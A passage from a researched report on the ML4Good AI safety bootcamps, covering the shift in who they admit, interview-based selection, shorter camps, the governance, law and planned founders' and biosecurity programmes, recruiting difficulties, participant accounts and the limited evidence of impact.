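The strength of this reasoning depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. A second-year student at a camp in 2025 might not be ready for a job until 2028, whereas an engineer or lawyer could move within months. If advanced AI is decades away, the student can contribute for more years and has less to lose by switching.

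For spring 2026, ML4Good was "especially excited" about early- to late-career professionals who could contribute directly in the near term. A few months later, ML4Good (2026) asked for people who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a BlueDot or university course, events with a student group, or extensive reading. This condition was mild, since extensive reading was enough to meet it, but it would have excluded some earlier participants. Some people at the British camp of March 2024 had never heard of effective altruism or the alignment problem, according to someone who was there.

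The summer call also suggests that the board got only part of what it wanted, since the next stage for many participants was evidently still more training. ML4Good described the camp as a way to move faster towards "a fellowship, a job, or an ambitious AI Safety project".

The teaching also became less technical. In 2022, trainees spent most of the day on technical work and heard about AI risk in the evenings. A participant in the 2024 German camp reported in *Reflections on ML4Good* that technical and non-technical content each took about half the time. Oliveira contrasted the camps with ARENA, a far more technical AI safety course from which ML4Good adapted some of its exercises. ML4Good had added material to help participants decide what kind of work to do.

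### Choosing 20 people from 150

In 2025 each round drew about 130 to 150 applications. ML4Good interviewed around 40 applicants and admitted about 20, or 13 to 15% of all applicants. It had previously relied on the written form alone, but staff added interviews because language models had made written answers hard to judge and motivation especially easy to fake.

The interview lasted about 15 minutes and consisted of three or four questions, mainly about the applicant's motives and plans, which counted for more than technical background. Forty such interviews take ten hours, which is little compared with the resources a camp requires, though applicants can rehearse for interviews too. ML4Good did not use AI to assess applications, and by summer 2026 it warned applicants that it would reject AI-written content. That rule is hard to enforce against anyone who edits carefully.

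Accepted applicants agreed to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to answer surveys afterwards. In Singapore, the preparation was the first three chapters of CeSIA's textbook.

Camps also became shorter. Ten days was still the standard in March 2025, when ML4Good published *ML4Good West & Central Europe*, and the governance camp planned for that July was the same length. The Singapore camp in September took eight days, as did all ten of the 2026 camps with dates. ML4Good gave no reason for the change. Only two of those ten camps were timed to fit around a single working week, which might suit people with jobs. Six ran over seven weekdays, at least as many as a well-timed ten-day camp would. Cost may have mattered more than fitting around jobs, since a shorter camp presumably needs less paid staff time.

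### Governance, law and plans for 2027

ML4Good's technical camps covered governance before there was a separate governance camp. One participant in the March 2024 British camp, who had nearly finished a two-year AI degree, had assumed that governance was unsuitable for someone so technical. The governance workshops changed this participant's mind more than anything else at the camp.

In May 2025, ML4Good (2025) announced a ten-day governance camp for 17 to 27 July that required no technical knowledge. It said participants would study governance frameworks and threat models (accounts of how AI could cause harm), analyse policy, practise public speaking and carry out a project. While the curriculum was still being developed, Oliveira said that around 40% of it came from the technical camp. Oliveira hoped to attract people from think tanks, people with experience of AI governance, and "super-connectors",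 presumably people good at putting others in touch.

The governance camp planned for France in 2025 probably took place. In August 2025, ML4Good counted 15 camps, a total that is easiest to explain if it includes this one. A reader commenting on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, an account of the British camp of March 2024, also mentioned having just attended "ML4Good France 2025", and ML4Good is not known to have planned any other camp in France that year. (The West European camp in May was probably in Italy, which ML4Good listed among its host countries on the day that camp began.) However, the reader found the account's description of a technical camp still accurate, so the comment may refer to a French technical camp that left no other record.

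By 2026 the single camp had become the Governance & Strategy track, which also covers operations, media and field-building. It accounted for four of the ten camps announced for that year. It still overlaps with the technical track, and ML4Good places some teachers from each track at the other's camps.

At least one of the four almost certainly took place. A project manager with no background in machine learning described a camp in Lyon in 2026 where participants did more reading than building, which suggests it was part of the governance track. They learned how companies train language models and test them for dangerous behaviour. They also studied the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and argued about how soon advanced AI would come.

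ML4Good then tried a programme for a single profession, law. It advertised for teaching assistants, with applications due by 1 May 2026, and asked candidates to name a question on which lawyers or regulators need more technical context. The programme was almost certainly the European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, which ML4Good ran in East Sussex that September with EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems. The seminar's *Application Form* lists the dates as 11 to 16 September.

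The seminar brought together 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. Hernandez, who helped lead it, had previously built a responsible-AI programme at a joint venture of the consulting firm Accenture. The participants followed an AI system from training to deployment and at each stage discussed questions from their own work, such as what to check before buying a system and where a vendor's safety claims fail.

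The seminar had a different aim from the other camps. Hernandez argues that people inside ordinary companies can make AI safer by writing stricter contracts and examining suppliers more closely, and that Europe has influence as a large market even without leading AI companies of its own. On this view, a lawyer who stays in the same job can be a success, but would be left out of a count of people who move into AI safety, like the one EffiSciences used in 2023.

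For 2027, ML4Good is looking for teachers for a founders' camp and for biosecurity (protection against dangerous biological agents). Founders' camp teachers need experience in both AI safety and starting organisations. Some of the groundwork may date from the Singapore camp, where Mike Zijdel of Catalyze, which helps start new organisations, was a guest speaker.

EffiSciences had already planned to use the format for biosecurity. In an appeal on Manifund, probably from late 2024 or 2025, it described a five-day residential camp for students and early-career professionals. Two postdoctoral virologists, Erwan Sallard and Sriram Kumar, would lead the camp, and Claybrough, who had taught at ML4Good camps, would help organise it. Participants would study how dangerous pathogens spread and how governments try to contain them. In groups, they would model epidemics, look for hazardous genetic sequences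 or assess national pandemic plans.

EffiSciences had €5,000 for lodging, food and insurance after an application to Erasmus+ failed. It asked for up to €5,000 more, first to cover participants' travel and then to pay the cooks, organisers and teachers at well below the market rate. Austin Chen approved a grant on behalf of Manifund, but there is no report of the camp.

| Programme | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
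|---|---|---|
| First governance camp | July 2025 | Probably held |
| Governance & Strategy track | April–October 2026 | Four camps announced, at least one almost certainly held |
| Law seminar | September 2026 | Held |
| Founders' camp | 2027 | Seeking teachers, no call for participants known |
| ML4Good's biosecurity programme | 2027 | Seeking teachers, no call for participants known |
| EffiSciences' biosecurity camp | Probably 2025 | Funded, not known to have taken place |

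### Finding people outside the network

All of these programmes need people who are not already in AI safety circles, and ML4Good has struggled to find them. Oliveira called marketing a "huge pain point". ML4Good had not worked out where to find motivated people outside its own circle or what message would attract them, and each additional camp made the problem worse.

ML4Good has recruited mostly through its existing network. It advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, and told readers that recommending people was among the most useful things they could do. Such referrals tend to produce applicants who resemble the people already involved. The announcement of the governance camp appeared on 16 May 2025 with a deadline of 21 May, which left very little time for news to reach civil servants who had never heard of ML4Good.

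Participants' routes to the camp are consistent with this. The project manager in Lyon found it on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. The participant who wrote *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* had used the same organisation's career-planning template in 2021. The reader who went to the French camp in 2025 decided to apply after reading that account.

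ML4Good has had more success in attracting people from different professions. The Lyon participants included lawyers, former consultants and policy researchers, and those in Singapore came from seven countries. But people from new professions may already be familiar with AI risk, such as a lawyer who has read about it for two years, and the request for a first step favours them.

The law seminar is the clearest exception. Its organisers looked for people with little or no exposure to AI safety or effective altruism, and one of its leaders had worked in the kind of job they were targeting. Recruiting through a profession may be the answer Oliveira was looking for. The evidence so far comes from only 19 people, and Hernandez described the seminar within weeks of it, too soon to know whether any of them had changed how their companies buy or use AI.

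### What participants reported

Seven participants' accounts of camps between 2024 and 2026 are available, and all seven writers recommend the camp. Most valued the company of others at the camp and the push to act more than the technical teaching, much as EffiSciences had argued in 2023.

The Singapore participant, for example, was unsure before the camp whether and how to enter AI safety. In *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, the participant describes learning that a beginner can contribute without an advanced degree, and feeling more drawn to the field because the people in it were welcoming. Many of the other participants spent their ten hours of project time setting up ways to hold each other to their plans.

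*My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* describes a participant who took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course in 2022 and came away defeatist. Their interest returned in 2023, probably because of the rapid progress of chatbots, but studying alone was slow, and the camp was a chance to speed up. In this case ML4Good helped someone who had already decided to enter the field, which is useful but a smaller effect than persuading a newcomer.

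The criticisms are more informative than the praise, because the writers had no reason to invent them.

- **Workload.** In March 2024 the British camp ran from 9am to 9pm on most days, and one participant found the late sessions less productive. By September the day ended at 7.30pm, before dinner, so the organisers had apparently listened.
- **Technical level.** The software engineer at the September camp thought some sessions were too technical for part of the group, and suggested parallel lectures and a check that people had done the preparation. In Germany the same month, a participant repeatedly asked for more technical content.
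- **Depth.** The German participant thought ten days could not make anyone even "remotely competent" in technical AI safety. The project manager in Lyon, who could not follow some of the harder material, thought the camp too broad for people already set on alignment research.
- **Paperwork.** The German participant also complained of too many feedback forms.

The group ranges from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, so it is unsurprising that some participants complained that the technical level was too high and others that it was too low. Separate tracks should help, though each track can still include people with very different levels of experience.

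The accounts are weak evidence of impact. The seven writers are about 2% of the more than 300 alumni ML4Good counted in August 2025, and participants who left disappointed had less reason to write. The camps also encourage people to write. The September 2024 account came out of a writing group that participants had formed as one of their commitments, and the Lyon participant began writing during project time. Local organisers commented on the draft of the Singapore account. None of this makes the accounts dishonest, but it makes their unanimous approval much less convincing.

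Nearly all the writers wrote soon after their camp, so they describe plans more than careers. In *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant says that many of the others later applied to programmes such as MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, or formed teams for hackathons. The Lyon participant was applying for governance jobs and for a fellowship in EU AI policy, and had not decided whether to work in the field full-time. None of the seven writers mentions getting a job through the camp, which is the most important gap in these accounts because the organisation now wants people to contribute quickly.

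### Jobs and ratings

ML4Good's lists of where its alumni have gone are the only published evidence on their jobs since 2023. In its spring 2026 call, it named the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The summer list was the same except that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, replaced the Berkeley centre.

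If the lists are accurate, at least one former participant has gone to each of seven respected organisations, which shows that participants can go on to such work, including in government. But ML4Good gives no numbers, job titles or dates, so the lists could represent anywhere from seven people to several dozen. MATS and CeSIA are also weaker evidence than the others. MATS is mainly another training programme, and CeSIA is ML4Good's former parent, so a job there is less indicative of how outside employers regard the camp.

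The lists also leave out what participants were doing before the camps. Some participants in the British camp of March 2024 already had full-time jobs connected with effective altruism. One of them could later have joined an AI safety institute and appeared on the lists even if the camp had made no difference.

In its biosecurity appeal, EffiSciences also reported that ML4Good participants rated their own understanding at 2.76 before the camp and 3.47 after it, and their willingness to recommend the camp at 9 out of 10. It did not state the scale for understanding, the number of people or which camps they attended. Any competent course should raise self-rated understanding. The increase may even understate what participants learned, because beginners often overrate their knowledge until they meet the difficult parts. It measures their confidence at the end of a camp, not what they did afterwards.

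No alumni survey or outside evaluation of ML4Good appears to be public. EffiSciences wrote that Open Philanthropy had found the camps cost-effective enough to fund more of them, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published that analysis. ML4Good itself must have a good deal of data, given the surveys participants agree to complete and the complaint about feedback forms.

Interviewers now choose people partly for their plans to work in AI safety, which adds to the selection problem that already made the 2023 results hard to interpret. But the interviews also make it easier to find a comparison group, because about 20 people in each round are interviewed but not given a place. ML4Good could ask these people and the alumni a year later what they were doing. Nine camps would provide about 180 people in each group. The comparison would still somewhat overstate the camp's effect, since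 interviewers presumably pick the stronger candidates.
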